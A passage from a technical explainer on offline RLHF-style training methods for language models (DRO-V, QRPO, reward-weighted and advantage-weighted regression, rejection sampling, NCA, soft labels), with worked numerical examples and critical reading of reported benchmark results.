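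The approximation holds when n is well above exp(σ²/β²), which is also roughly the number of samples needed for a usable estimate. With σ = 1, that number is about 3 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, which the paper rounds to 10^40. The number grows so fast because most of Z comes from responses whose scores lie around σ/β standard deviations above the mean. At β = 0.1, sampling will never reach those responses because they are ten standard deviations above the mean.

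Real scores have an upper limit, so the problem is less extreme in practice, but it appears even with four responses. At β = 0.1, D accounts for almost all of Z. Ten samples from the reference policy miss D about 35% of the time, and the estimate of β log Z is then about 1.85 instead of 2.77. Dividing the error by β gives 9.2, so every target probability is too high by a factor of e^9.2, or about 10,000. A few dozen samples would fix this example, but the best responses of a real language model are much rarer than one in ten.

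### Learning the constant with a second network

Richemond and colleagues train a second network to predict the constant. Their framework is Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), and DRO-V is the version with a value function V(x), which takes a prompt and outputs a single number. The correct value of V(x) is β log Z(x). The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta,V)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-s_\theta(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

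where s_θ is the implicit reward and μ is whatever distribution the stored responses came from.

The optimal policy and the correct constant bring this loss to zero. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other combination does, provided that μ and the reference policy have the same support, meaning that they can produce exactly the same set of responses to each prompt. As with regression on score gaps, the proof uses the fact that the probabilities have to sum to 1, which they do only when V = β log Z. Since the loss is zero only when both networks are right, training doesn't need to enforce any link between them.

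Without the support condition, zero loss does not determine the policy. If the data contain only A and B at β = 1, the loss can reach zero with any V of about 0.2 or more. At the lowest of these values, the policy gives all its probability to A and B. Even at the correct V of 1.55, the loss does not determine how the policy splits probability between C and D.

Learning from one response per prompt is even harder, because each prompt gives one equation for two unknowns, the value and the implicit reward. A value network that memorised every score would reduce the loss to zero without changing the policy. For D, V = 3 and an implicit reward of 0 fit perfectly. DRO-V can learn from such data only if the value network generalises, so that V(x) reflects how responses to similar prompts tend to score. The theorem doesn't address this, because it assumes full coverage of every prompt.

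### Why the value term is more than a baseline

Gradient descent moves the two networks along these directions:

$$\text{value: }\;\big(r-s_\theta-V\big)\,\nabla V(x)$$

$$\text{policy: }\;\beta\Big[(r-V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

V moves towards the average of r − s_θ over the stored responses. Training raises the log-probability of responses that score above V and lowers that of those that score below it, while the squared term pulls the policy towards the reference. Richemond and colleagues drop the leading β from the policy step, which worked better in practice. If V has settled at the reference policy's average score of 1.00, the initial pushes on A, B, C and D are −1, 0, +1 and +2. As the policy improves, V should rise to 1.55, where all four errors are zero.

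The policy step resembles a policy gradient with V as its baseline. A baseline drops out of the average update only when the responses come from the current policy, so with stored responses V affects where training ends up. For example, if the data follow the reference policy and V stays at 0, the policy that minimises the loss gives D a probability of about 0.21, half of the correct 0.43. Similarly, the average gradient of the squared term matches that of the KL penalty only when the samples come from the current policy.

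Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong value estimate. Let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss when V is held fixed, and let V^π be the value that would fit that policy best, which is its average r − s_θ over the data. Then for every response

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right|\le\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_{y'}\left|\big(V^{\pi}(x)-V(x)\big)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_V(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}\Big)\right|$$

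The error in V matters more when β is small or when the policy gives some response a much higher probability than the data did. If the data match the policy exactly, the last bracket is zero and the error does no harm, as the on-policy argument implies.

With V held at the reference policy's average score of 1.00, β = 1, and data from the reference policy, the best-fitting policy assigns A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.13, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.30. The correct probabilities are 0.085, 0.173, 0.314 and 0.427. The largest error in log-probability is about 0.45, which is within the bound of 1.2.

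Some developers use this substitution on purpose. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses a method that repeats the same squared regression, using the latest policy as the reference each round, and replaces β log Z with the average reward. According to the paper, this approximation has an implicit regularising effect. The same happens in the example, where the policy moves towards D, but less far than the exact solution does. The average score is never above β log Z, and the gap widens as β falls, from 0.55 at β = 1 to 1.77 at β = 0.1.

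### How well DRO-V works in practice

Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models, an older encoder-decoder family, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They used prompts and scored responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers of many models. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO-V beat KTO, a method that needs only good and bad labels, at both sizes.

In tests on the smaller model, performance depended on how the value was estimated. After 10,000 training steps, the standard version of DRO-V won 76.6% of comparisons with the starting model. A version that used one value for a whole batch of prompts won 72.1%, and one in which the policy and value function shared a network won 55.5%. DRO-V therefore needs a second network in memory, which loses some of the simplicity of offline training. It was also sensitive to β, with win rates in longer runs of 78.9% at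 β = 1 and 70.5% at β = 0.1.

Richemond and colleagues also tried training without the second network. If V always takes its best value for the current policy, the loss becomes half the variance of r − s_θ across the responses to a prompt. With two responses, this is the pairwise regression on score gaps. A single response has no variance, so their policy-only variant, DRO-P, takes the variance across a batch of different prompts, which assumes that all the prompts share the same value of V. DRO-P improved on the starting model but did worse than DRO-V.

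### Replacing the score by its rank

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, avoids estimating the constant by changing the reward. Z depends only on how the reference policy's scores are distributed, so a reward with a known distribution has a known Z. QRPO replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

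$$R_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big]$$

A response that beats 90% of what the reference would produce has a quantile of 0.9. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt and whatever the reward model. By definition, 10% of responses fall in the bottom tenth, 10% in the next tenth, and so on. The average of exp(R_q/β) is then a simple integral:

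$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

This constant is the same for every prompt. The QRPO loss puts it into the regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z_q-s_\theta(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Before training, the reference model generates n responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The quantile of a stored response is the fraction of those n scores that are at or below its own score. Training generates no further responses, and the n responses can also serve as training data.

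At β = 0.1, β log Z_q is about 0.77, so responses above the 0.77 quantile should gain probability and the rest should lose it. A response at the 0.9 quantile has a target probability of exp((0.9 − 0.77)/0.1), or about 3.7, times its reference probability. For a median response, the target is about 0.07 times the reference probability. If the training responses come from the reference model, only the top 23% should gain probability. The break-even quantile rises to 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001, so an overall fall in the probability of the training data is normal and not by itself a sign of a problem.

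The quantile is still noisy because it is estimated from n samples. The estimate has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n) for a true quantile q, or 0.095 for q = 0.9 and n = 10. This noise is far smaller than the noise in an estimate of Z at β = 0.1, but it still matters. Because the quantile is divided by β, an error of one standard deviation changes the target probability by a factor of about 2.6.

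### What the quantile changes

Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as learning from absolute rewards, but it optimises a response's rank among the reference's responses. Its optimum therefore differs from that of the raw reward. If D scored 30 instead of 3, its quantile would still be 1. Using ranks keeps outlier scores from dominating training, as they can in a squared regression on score gaps, and lets the same β carry over between reward models with different scales. But a response gets the same quantile whether it is slightly better than the next best or far better. Stored responses that beat everything the reference can produce all have a quantile of 1, so the signal weakens as the policy improves on its reference. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference between rounds.

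The new optimum resembles best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Using the logarithm of the quantile as the reward would give best-of-N exactly, with N = 1/β + 1. Matrenok and colleagues prove that a whole class of increasing transformations of the quantile lead to nearly the same policy when β is small. At β = 0.1 the comparison is with the best of 11:

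| Quantile of the response | QRPO: multiple of reference probability | Best of 11: multiple of reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 11 |

The two agree closely on top-scoring responses, but QRPO gives slightly more probability to mediocre ones. A response's target probability can't be much above 1/β times its reference probability, whereas there is no such fixed cap with raw scores.

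The formula for Z_q assumes continuous scores, but the running example has only four possible scores. The quantiles of A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. At β = 0.1 the true Z is about 4,170, but the formula gives 2,200, so the target probabilities would add up to 1.9 instead of 1. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version that estimates how often each value occurs. It gives target probabilities of 0.53 for D, 0.39 for C, 0.08 for B and 0.005 for A. The optimum for the raw scores at the same β gives D a probability of 0.9999.

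Ties cause another problem. If every reference solution to a programming problem fails every test, a new solution that also fails every test has a quantile of 1, so its target is the maximum increase.

Any function f can reshape the quantile before training, and it gives a constant Z = ∫ exp(f(t)/β) dt that can be calculated once for each β. For example, the inverse of the normal distribution function turns the quantiles into normally distributed rewards, with Z = exp(1/(2β²)). This restores a long upper tail, but the tail is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't recover the original gaps between scores. The logarithm of the quantile did slightly worse than the plain quantile in preliminary tests.

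### QRPO against methods that use pairs

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, training 225 models with each algorithm. They started from a Llama 8B model and Mistral 7B Instruct, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning. For chat they used UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air, a set of about 98,000 prompts with responses from a stronger Llama model. ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL. It also ranked the response pairs for DPO and SimPO, except the original UltraFeedback pairs.

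Each algorithm was tested with nine combinations of learning rate and β and with six kinds of training data. The data were either the dataset's own responses or new ones from the starting model, with or without supervised training on the better responses first. The best model was chosen on a validation set and evaluated on a separate test set. The experiments omitted DRO-V because it trains two networks and has no public implementation, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods for single responses.

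The chat figures below are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The last row gives the average share of unit tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
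| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama, LeetCode | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO ranks first or ties for first in every row, but its lead is clear only with Llama. With Mistral, it is 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on one dataset and ties with DPO and SimPO on the other. Without the length correction, DPO beats QRPO on both datasets with Mistral, by 49.8% to 46.6% and 39.0% to 36.7%.

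The ArmoRM scores matter more for judging how well the methods optimise a proxy reward. QRPO didn't get the highest unadjusted score in any of the four chat settings. SimPO scored highest with Llama and DPO with Mistral, though several margins were tiny. Model selection also left out the KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which method did best on the full RLHF objective.

LeetCode is the test that should favour QRPO, because each program naturally gets a numerical reward and turning rewards into pairs discards information. Matrenok and colleagues generated 20 solutions to each of about 2,600 problems and used them both as training data and to estimate the quantiles. QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on the test problems, but the two were level on the validation problems, at 31.6% for QRPO and 31.7% for DPO. This is weak evidence of an advantage, also because each set held only about 114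 problems and the error bars, which come from repeatedly sampling the same trained models, leave out the variation between training runs.

### How much of the score did QRPO use?

More reference responses should give better quantile estimates, and Matrenok and colleagues tested when this helps. When the training responses came from the reference model, the average reward rose steadily with the number of reference scores. With Magpie-Air's own responses, one or three reference scores were enough. Most of those responses score higher than nearly everything the reference model produces, so extra samples add little.

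The main chat runs used one reference score per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. With one score, the estimated quantile is 1 if the stored response scored at least as high as a single random response from the reference, and 0 otherwise, so each response gives a binary training signal, much like a preference label. Squared regression fits averages, so a network can still roughly recover the true quantile by pooling many similar prompts.

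These runs also used very small values of β, from 0.0003 to 0.003. At β = 0.0003, the target for a winning response is about 3,300 times its reference probability, and the target for a losing response is practically zero. Training stops long before the policy reaches these targets.

One of the main arguments for using single responses is that fixed targets should prevent likelihood displacement, in which good responses lose probability along with bad ones. In the runs on stored preference data, the better responses gained probability and the worse ones lost it at β = 0.1. Their average quantiles were about 0.91 and 0.45, on either side of the break-even point. At β = 0.01 and below, both lost probability, which weakens the argument. The best chat model came from that range, and Matrenok and colleagues attribute its success to generalisation, in which lowering the probability of bad responses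 more than that of good ones happened to shift probability to better text. They also saw models in this range improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and advise against such small values when a model has to handle many kinds of task.

Reward-trained models often come to favour long answers. Among answers from the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer ones had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but there was little such trend under QRPO and REBEL. ArmoRM was trained with a correction for length, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that its scores keep the correction but that converting them to preferences loses it. This explanation fits REBEL, which uses the actual gaps between scores, better than it fits QRPO, whose quantiles in this setting were all 0 or 1.

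A model's answers can still be long when its implicit reward is only weakly linked to length. With Llama on UltraFeedback, QRPO's win rate fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after the length correction, which suggests that its answers were long.

### Estimating the constant from the dataset

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, propose a shortcut that needs neither a value network nor new samples. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization, adds up the terms of Z for the responses that the dataset holds for each prompt:

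$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{stored}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}$$

It then runs the same squared regression with β log Ẑ(x) as the constant. If the data include all four responses, this is exact. If they include only A and B, Ẑ is 1.215 instead of 4.70, and the target probabilities are 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. These add up to 1, so no probability is left for the two best responses, and the expected reward falls from 1.00 to 0.67.

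In any dataset, dividing by a sum over the stored responses gives those responses a total target probability of 1. Any particular long response in real text has a tiny probability, so training towards these targets amounts to memorising the dataset, with the probability divided among the stored responses according to their scores. A sampling estimate of Z would instead average exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy, without multiplying by their probabilities. This estimate would be noisy, but it would not require unseen responses to have zero probability.

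Faye and colleagues still report large gains. They trained six models, from a 77-million-parameter Flan-T5 to 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4o preferred their method to DRO between 84% and 90% of the time. On four outside benchmarks, the range was 50% to 60%. One would expect such a drop if much of the gain came from imitating the style of UltraFeedback's responses. The baselines may also have been weak. Every method used β = 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, at least 100 times the rates Matrenok and colleagues used for models of similar size, and DRO's KL divergence grew steeply on the Llama and Qwen models.

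The paper's ablations suggest that the estimate of Z contributes little. With Llama-3-8B, the full method beat the supervised baseline 89.1% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a version without Z. Another test kept only a quarter of the responses to each prompt, which leaves roughly one because UltraFeedback has about four per prompt, and the win rate was still 85.4%. With one stored response, Ẑ has a single term, so the score cancels out of the target and the target probability is 1 whether the response is good or bad.

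## How can reward scores weight or select responses for supervised training?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every stored response in the same way, whether the response is good or bad. The simplest way to use reward scores is to keep this procedure but favour better responses, either by giving them more weight or by selecting them for training. With the right weights, supervised training has the same exact optimum as the regressions on score gaps and single scores.

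### The weighted loss

The derivation starts from the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the policy, with the average taken over the tilted distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_y\pi^*(y\mid x)\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\sum_y\pi^*(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The first sum does not depend on the policy. In the second, replacing π* with π_ref exp(r/β)/Z gives an average over the reference policy's responses. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as minimising

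$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is ordinary likelihood training with a weight on each response. At β = 1, the weights for A, B, C and D are 0.21, 0.58, 1.57 and 4.27. The method can run offline because the policy being trained doesn't need to generate responses.

An error in the partition function Z(x) matters less here than in a regression on single scores, because it scales all the weights for a prompt by the same factor. This changes how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts, but not which policy is best for it. The weights are also all positive, so no term pushes down a response's probability, which removes the main cause of the likelihood displacement seen with DPO.

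Coverage remains a problem because, if the data contain only A and B, the weighted loss has the same memorised solution as Faye and colleagues' method. Only early stopping or the network's generalisation keeps training from reaching that solution.

The weights are also correct only if the reference policy produced the data. If the dataset held all four responses equally often, the same weights would lead to probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64 instead of 0.085, 0.173, 0.314 and 0.427. To correct this, each weight can be multiplied by the response's probability under the reference policy and divided by its probability in the data, if the probability in the data is known.

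### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence above is the *forward* KL, whereas maximising the RLHF objective minimises the reverse KL. Both have the same optimum, π*, if the network can represent it, but otherwise their optima differ.

Suppose a network cannot tell A from D and always gives them equal probability. At β = 0.5, the best policies it can reach are:

| | A | B | C | D | RLHF objective |
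|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 1.99 |
| Lowest forward KL | 0.378 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.378 | 1.38 |
| Lowest reverse KL | 0.190 | 0.105 | 0.516 | 0.190 | 1.53 |

The forward KL heavily penalises a policy that gives little probability to a response that is likely under the target. Minimising it keeps D likely but leaves a 38% chance of A, the worst response. Minimising the reverse KL shifts probability to C, which makes A unlikely but also makes D much less likely. Weighted training can therefore leave more probability on poor text than the RLHF objective would. How much this matters for a large language model depends on how closely the network can fit π*.

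### A few responses carry most of the weight

Exponential weights grow quickly as β falls. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted responses would give an average about as reliable as the weighted one:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of responses when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single response has all the weight. For a dataset with one copy each of A, B, C and D:

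| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's share of the total weight | 64% | 86% | 98% |
| Effective sample size | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.04 |

At β = 0.25, training on the four weighted responses is almost the same as training on D alone. Larger datasets have the same problem. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is about exp(−σ²/β²) times the number of responses. With σ = 1, 10,000 stored responses give an effective sample size of about 3,700 at β = 1 and 180 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the effective sample size is about one per nine million responses, so the highest-scoring response would dominate any realistic dataset. Regression on scores uses the data more evenly, because the policy is also trained to match a target for each low-scoring response.

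### Baselines and clipping in robot control

Weighted training is older than RLHF. Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression for robot control in 2007. In each round, the method samples new actions from the current policy and fits a new policy to them, weighting each action by exp(return/β), where the return is the total reward that followed the action. As with REBEL, each round moves the target further from the original policy.

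*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) made three main changes. It subtracted a baseline V, a learned estimate of the average return from the current situation, so the weight is exp((return − V)/β). It capped the weights so that occasional huge values don't destabilise training. It also reused old data, adding about 2,000 new samples per round to a buffer of the latest 50,000. The method, AWR, still collects new samples by default, but it can also train on a fixed dataset without modification.

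On a simulated four-legged walker, AWR reached an average return of 5,067, compared with 181 for reward-weighted regression, 1,161 for PPO and 5,909 for soft actor-critic, another off-policy method. Removing the baseline or the old data made AWR noticeably worse. In the fully offline test, Peng and colleagues trained AWR on a million recorded time steps for each task, and it learned policies that matched or beat the ones that produced the recordings.

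A baseline that depends only on the prompt divides all of the prompt's weights by the same number, so it leaves the prompt's target and effective sample size unchanged. It does change how much the prompt counts relative to others. Without a baseline, at β = 1, a prompt whose scores are all 5 points higher than those of an otherwise identical prompt would count about 148 times as much. Since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, such differences can be meaningless. The ideal baseline is β log Z(x), which gives every prompt an average weight of 1 over the reference's responses. The prompt's average score is easier to estimate, but using it as the baseline gives more influence to prompts with widely spread scores.

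Clipping the weights does change the target, because a cap of w_max on the weights is equivalent to a ceiling of V + β log w_max on the scores. This makes training steadier by ignoring differences among the best responses. At β = 0.25 with a cap of 20 and a baseline of 1.5, the ceiling is 2.25, so D counts as if it scored 2.25 instead of 3, and the effective sample size rises from 1.04 to 1.7. With the same cap and no baseline, the ceiling drops to 0.75, and B, C and D all get the same weight.

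### Weights for language models

Two recent methods apply weighting to multi-turn conversations. *DRIFT* (2026) follows the derivation closely. A fixed reference policy generates all the conversations before training, and supervised training then weights them based on their returns. It matched or exceeded multi-turn reinforcement learning baselines while training about as efficiently as supervised fine-tuning.

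Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, use the score itself as the weight instead of its exponential. Their method, Refit, also trains on a fixed dataset. Its justification is the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, applied to the ratio u between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the policy π₀ that produced the data. If no score is negative, this gives

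$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The two sides are equal when the policy is π₀, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above its starting value has a higher expected reward than π₀.

That guarantees improvement but not an optimum. The policy that maximises the bound is π₀ multiplied by the score and normalised, which in the running example gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The expected reward rises from 1.00 to 2.00. The left-hand side has no KL penalty, so it would be highest with all the probability on D. The result also depends on the scores' zero point. If every score were 5 points higher, the same procedure would raise the expected reward only to 1.17 on the original scale. Exponential weights would give the same policy in both cases.

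A second version, Swift, subtracts the mean score for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the dependence on the zero point, but gives responses below the mean negative weights. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the lower bound then no longer holds. The loss also has no finite minimum, because a negatively weighted response can always lose more probability, much as under DPO with a single label per pair. Their runs make only one pass over the data, which limits how far these probabilities fall.

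They tested both versions on six question-answering datasets, using three-step conversations generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored by GPT-4o. One comparison method fine-tuned only on the highest-reward conversations from the same data. When the model had to write out its reasoning, Refit was more accurate than this selection method on five of the six datasets, by 3 to 11 percentage points. Without written reasoning, the two were within 2.4 points of each other on science questions from ARC and OpenBookQA and on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

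Refit's accuracy gains are poor evidence that it optimises its proxy reward, the GPT-4o score used as the training weight. With written reasoning on MMLU, Refit raised accuracy from 28% to 71%, but the average score fell from 5.87 to 5.59. The score also fell on two other datasets.

### Direct Advantage Regression

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, bring AWR to language models and sample new responses at every training step, so their method is online. It uses two KL penalties. One, with coefficient β, keeps the policy near the fixed reference, and the other, with a coefficient written here as λ, keeps each update near the current policy π_t. The weight on a sampled response is

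$$w(x,y)=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}}\exp\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta+\lambda}\right)$$

where the advantage A is the score minus the average score of the responses sampled for that prompt. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have already become more likely than under the reference. It also stops the target from moving away indefinitely, as it does in reward-weighted regression. If every update were exact, repeating it would lead to the tilted distribution for β, whatever the value of λ, which affects only the speed.

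The practical version instead divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, so the strength of the penalty depends on how widely the scores in that batch vary. It also caps the weights at 20. On a helpfulness task, the best setting was β + λ = 0.05. At this setting, ignoring the reference factor, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above the mean reaches the cap, and one 0.15 below it has a weight of 1/20. If scores are normally distributed, 88% of responses lie outside this band, so the method comes close to keeping the above-average responses and dropping the rest.

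This may explain why a much simpler baseline, repeated fine-tuning on the best of several samples, did nearly as well as Direct Advantage Regression. He et al. trained Qwen2-7B on scores from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. Direct Advantage Regression won 98.3% of comparisons on summarisation, 92.7% on helpfulness and 85.8% on harmlessness. The baseline won 98.1%, 88.3% and 84.4%, although its summaries were much longer. RLOO won 80.2%, 88.3% and 84.6%.

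### Selecting responses by rejection sampling

Instead of weighting responses, a developer can discard some of them at random so that the remaining ones follow the tilted distribution. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, draw candidates from the starting model and accept each one with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

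where r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. For a single draw at β = 1, the acceptance probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities and normalising gives exactly the β = 1 optimum.

A smaller β wastes more candidates. The procedure accepts about 23% of them at β = 1 and 13% at β = 0.5. As β approaches 0, it accepts only the highest-scoring response, so the acceptance rate falls to that response's probability under the reference model, which is 10% in this example but tiny for a real model.

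Liu and colleagues generate 64 candidates per prompt and accept 8 distinct ones. With a finite number of candidates, this only approximates sampling from the tilted distribution. In the running example, asking for four distinct responses would return all four at any β. Their method, RSO, then pairs the accepted responses, uses a reward model to label the winner of each pair, and trains on the pairs with a DPO-style loss rather than using the responses for supervised training. The loss has a separate coefficient, which they set to 0.05 in the main runs, while the sampling used β = 0.5. The rejection step therefore determines which pairs the policy learns from, but not how large a gap it learns to put between the two responses in a pair.

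The experiments separate the effect of new samples from the effect of rejection. The table gives win rates for a 770-million-parameter T5 model against the datasets' reference responses, as judged by PaLM 2.

| Training | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the best sampled response | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| DPO on the original human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% |
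| DPO loss on pairs from the starting model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| DPO loss on pairs after rejection sampling (RSO) | 71.9% | 41.0% |

On the dialogues, almost all the gain over ordinary DPO comes from sampling the starting model and labelling the pairs with a reward model, and rejection sampling adds only 1.4 points. It adds 2.9 points on the summaries, but a knockout tournament among all 64 candidates, without rejection sampling, reached 71.1%. The difference was larger with human raters, who were shown one summary from each of the three DPO-style models. They chose RSO's summary 48% of the time, ordinary DPO's 21% and the one from the model trained on unfiltered pairs 10%.

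### Matching a softmax of the scores

Chen and colleagues' losses for explicit scores avoid extreme weights by comparing the K stored responses to a prompt with one another. Both come from noise contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from samples of another distribution. Here the two are the tilted distribution and the reference policy. With ℓ_i for the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to that under the reference, the losses are

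$$q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^K q_i\log\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^K\Big[q_i\log\sigma(\ell_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-\ell_i)\Big]$$

InfoNCA treats the problem as identifying which of K responses came from the tilted distribution. The softmax q gives the correct odds, and training matches the policy's odds to them, as in the KL version of regression on score gaps. As with the other losses on gaps, the stored responses can therefore all lose probability together.

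NCA trains the classifier to tell whether a single response came from the tilted distribution or the reference. The first term of the loss raises the response's probability and the second lowers it. They balance when the response's probability is K × q_i times its reference probability. The highest-scoring response always has a q_i of at least 1/K, so at the balance point it is at least as likely as under the reference, which is how NCA protects the absolute likelihood of good responses.

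The protection depends on a rough estimate of Z from the K stored scores. With one copy each of A, B, C and D at β = 1, NCA's targets are 0.13, 0.35, 0.95 and 2.58 times the reference probabilities. The correct multiples are 0.21, 0.58, 1.57 and 4.27. D is more common in this dataset than among the reference's responses, so the estimate of Z is too high and every target is too low. As a result, C loses a little probability when it should gain some. The targets also can't exceed K times the reference probability. Chen and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a tuned coefficient, and a value below 1 loosens this limit.

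Mistral 7B models trained on all four scored responses to each UltraFeedback prompt scored 7.63 on MT-Bench with InfoNCA and 7.52 with NCA, compared with 7.34 for DPO on one pair per prompt. Human raters preferred InfoNCA to that DPO model 56.9% of the time and NCA 59.4%. However, they also preferred a DPO model trained on pairs of the best response with each of the other three 58.1% of the time, even though it scored only 7.22 on MT-Bench. The raters' preference for InfoNCA and NCA could therefore be due as much to the additional responses as to the use of their scores.

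NCA's clearest advantage came on reasoning tasks, where it was trained on preference pairs without reward scores. Averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, DPO lowered the accuracy of the larger Mistral model, Mixtral 8×7B, from 56.3% to 50.1%, while NCA raised it to 57.9%. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. NCA improved the 7B model much more, from 24.5% to 35.7%, while DPO raised it only to 25.5%. But the 7B model, unlike Mixtral, had not already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, so much of its gain may have come from learning to imitate them.

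## When scores label pairs, are probabilities better than hard preferences?

Stored scores can also be used to label pairs of responses for DPO or a related method. A hard label records only which response the reward model scored higher, while a soft label records the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response would win, σ(score gap).

In the running example, D scores 3 points more than A, so the soft label for that pair is about 0.95. For two responses that score 2.2 and 2.0, the soft label is about 0.55. Both pairs get the same hard label, although the preference is clear in the first pair and nearly even in the second.

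### Where each label sends the policy

Both kinds of label fit into one cross-entropy loss. With p for the label on y₁ and Δs_θ for the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[p\log\sigma(\Delta s_\theta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta s_\theta)\Big]$$

Setting p = 1, a hard label, gives the DPO loss. Training pushes the implicit gap Δs_θ up in proportion to p − σ(Δs_θ), which stays positive when p = 1, so the gap keeps widening. With a soft label, the loss is the KL version of regression on score gaps, and training stops when the implicit gap equals the score gap.

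DPO soon overshoots on the near-tie, because its push is still 0.45 when the implicit gap passes 0.2. On D and A, the push is almost zero by the time the gap reaches 3. Hard labels therefore distort near-ties the most. If D scored 2.2 instead of 3, the β = 1 optimum would still make C about 1.6 times as likely as D, because the reference policy favours C two to one. But DPO on the hard label would keep raising D's probability relative to C's.

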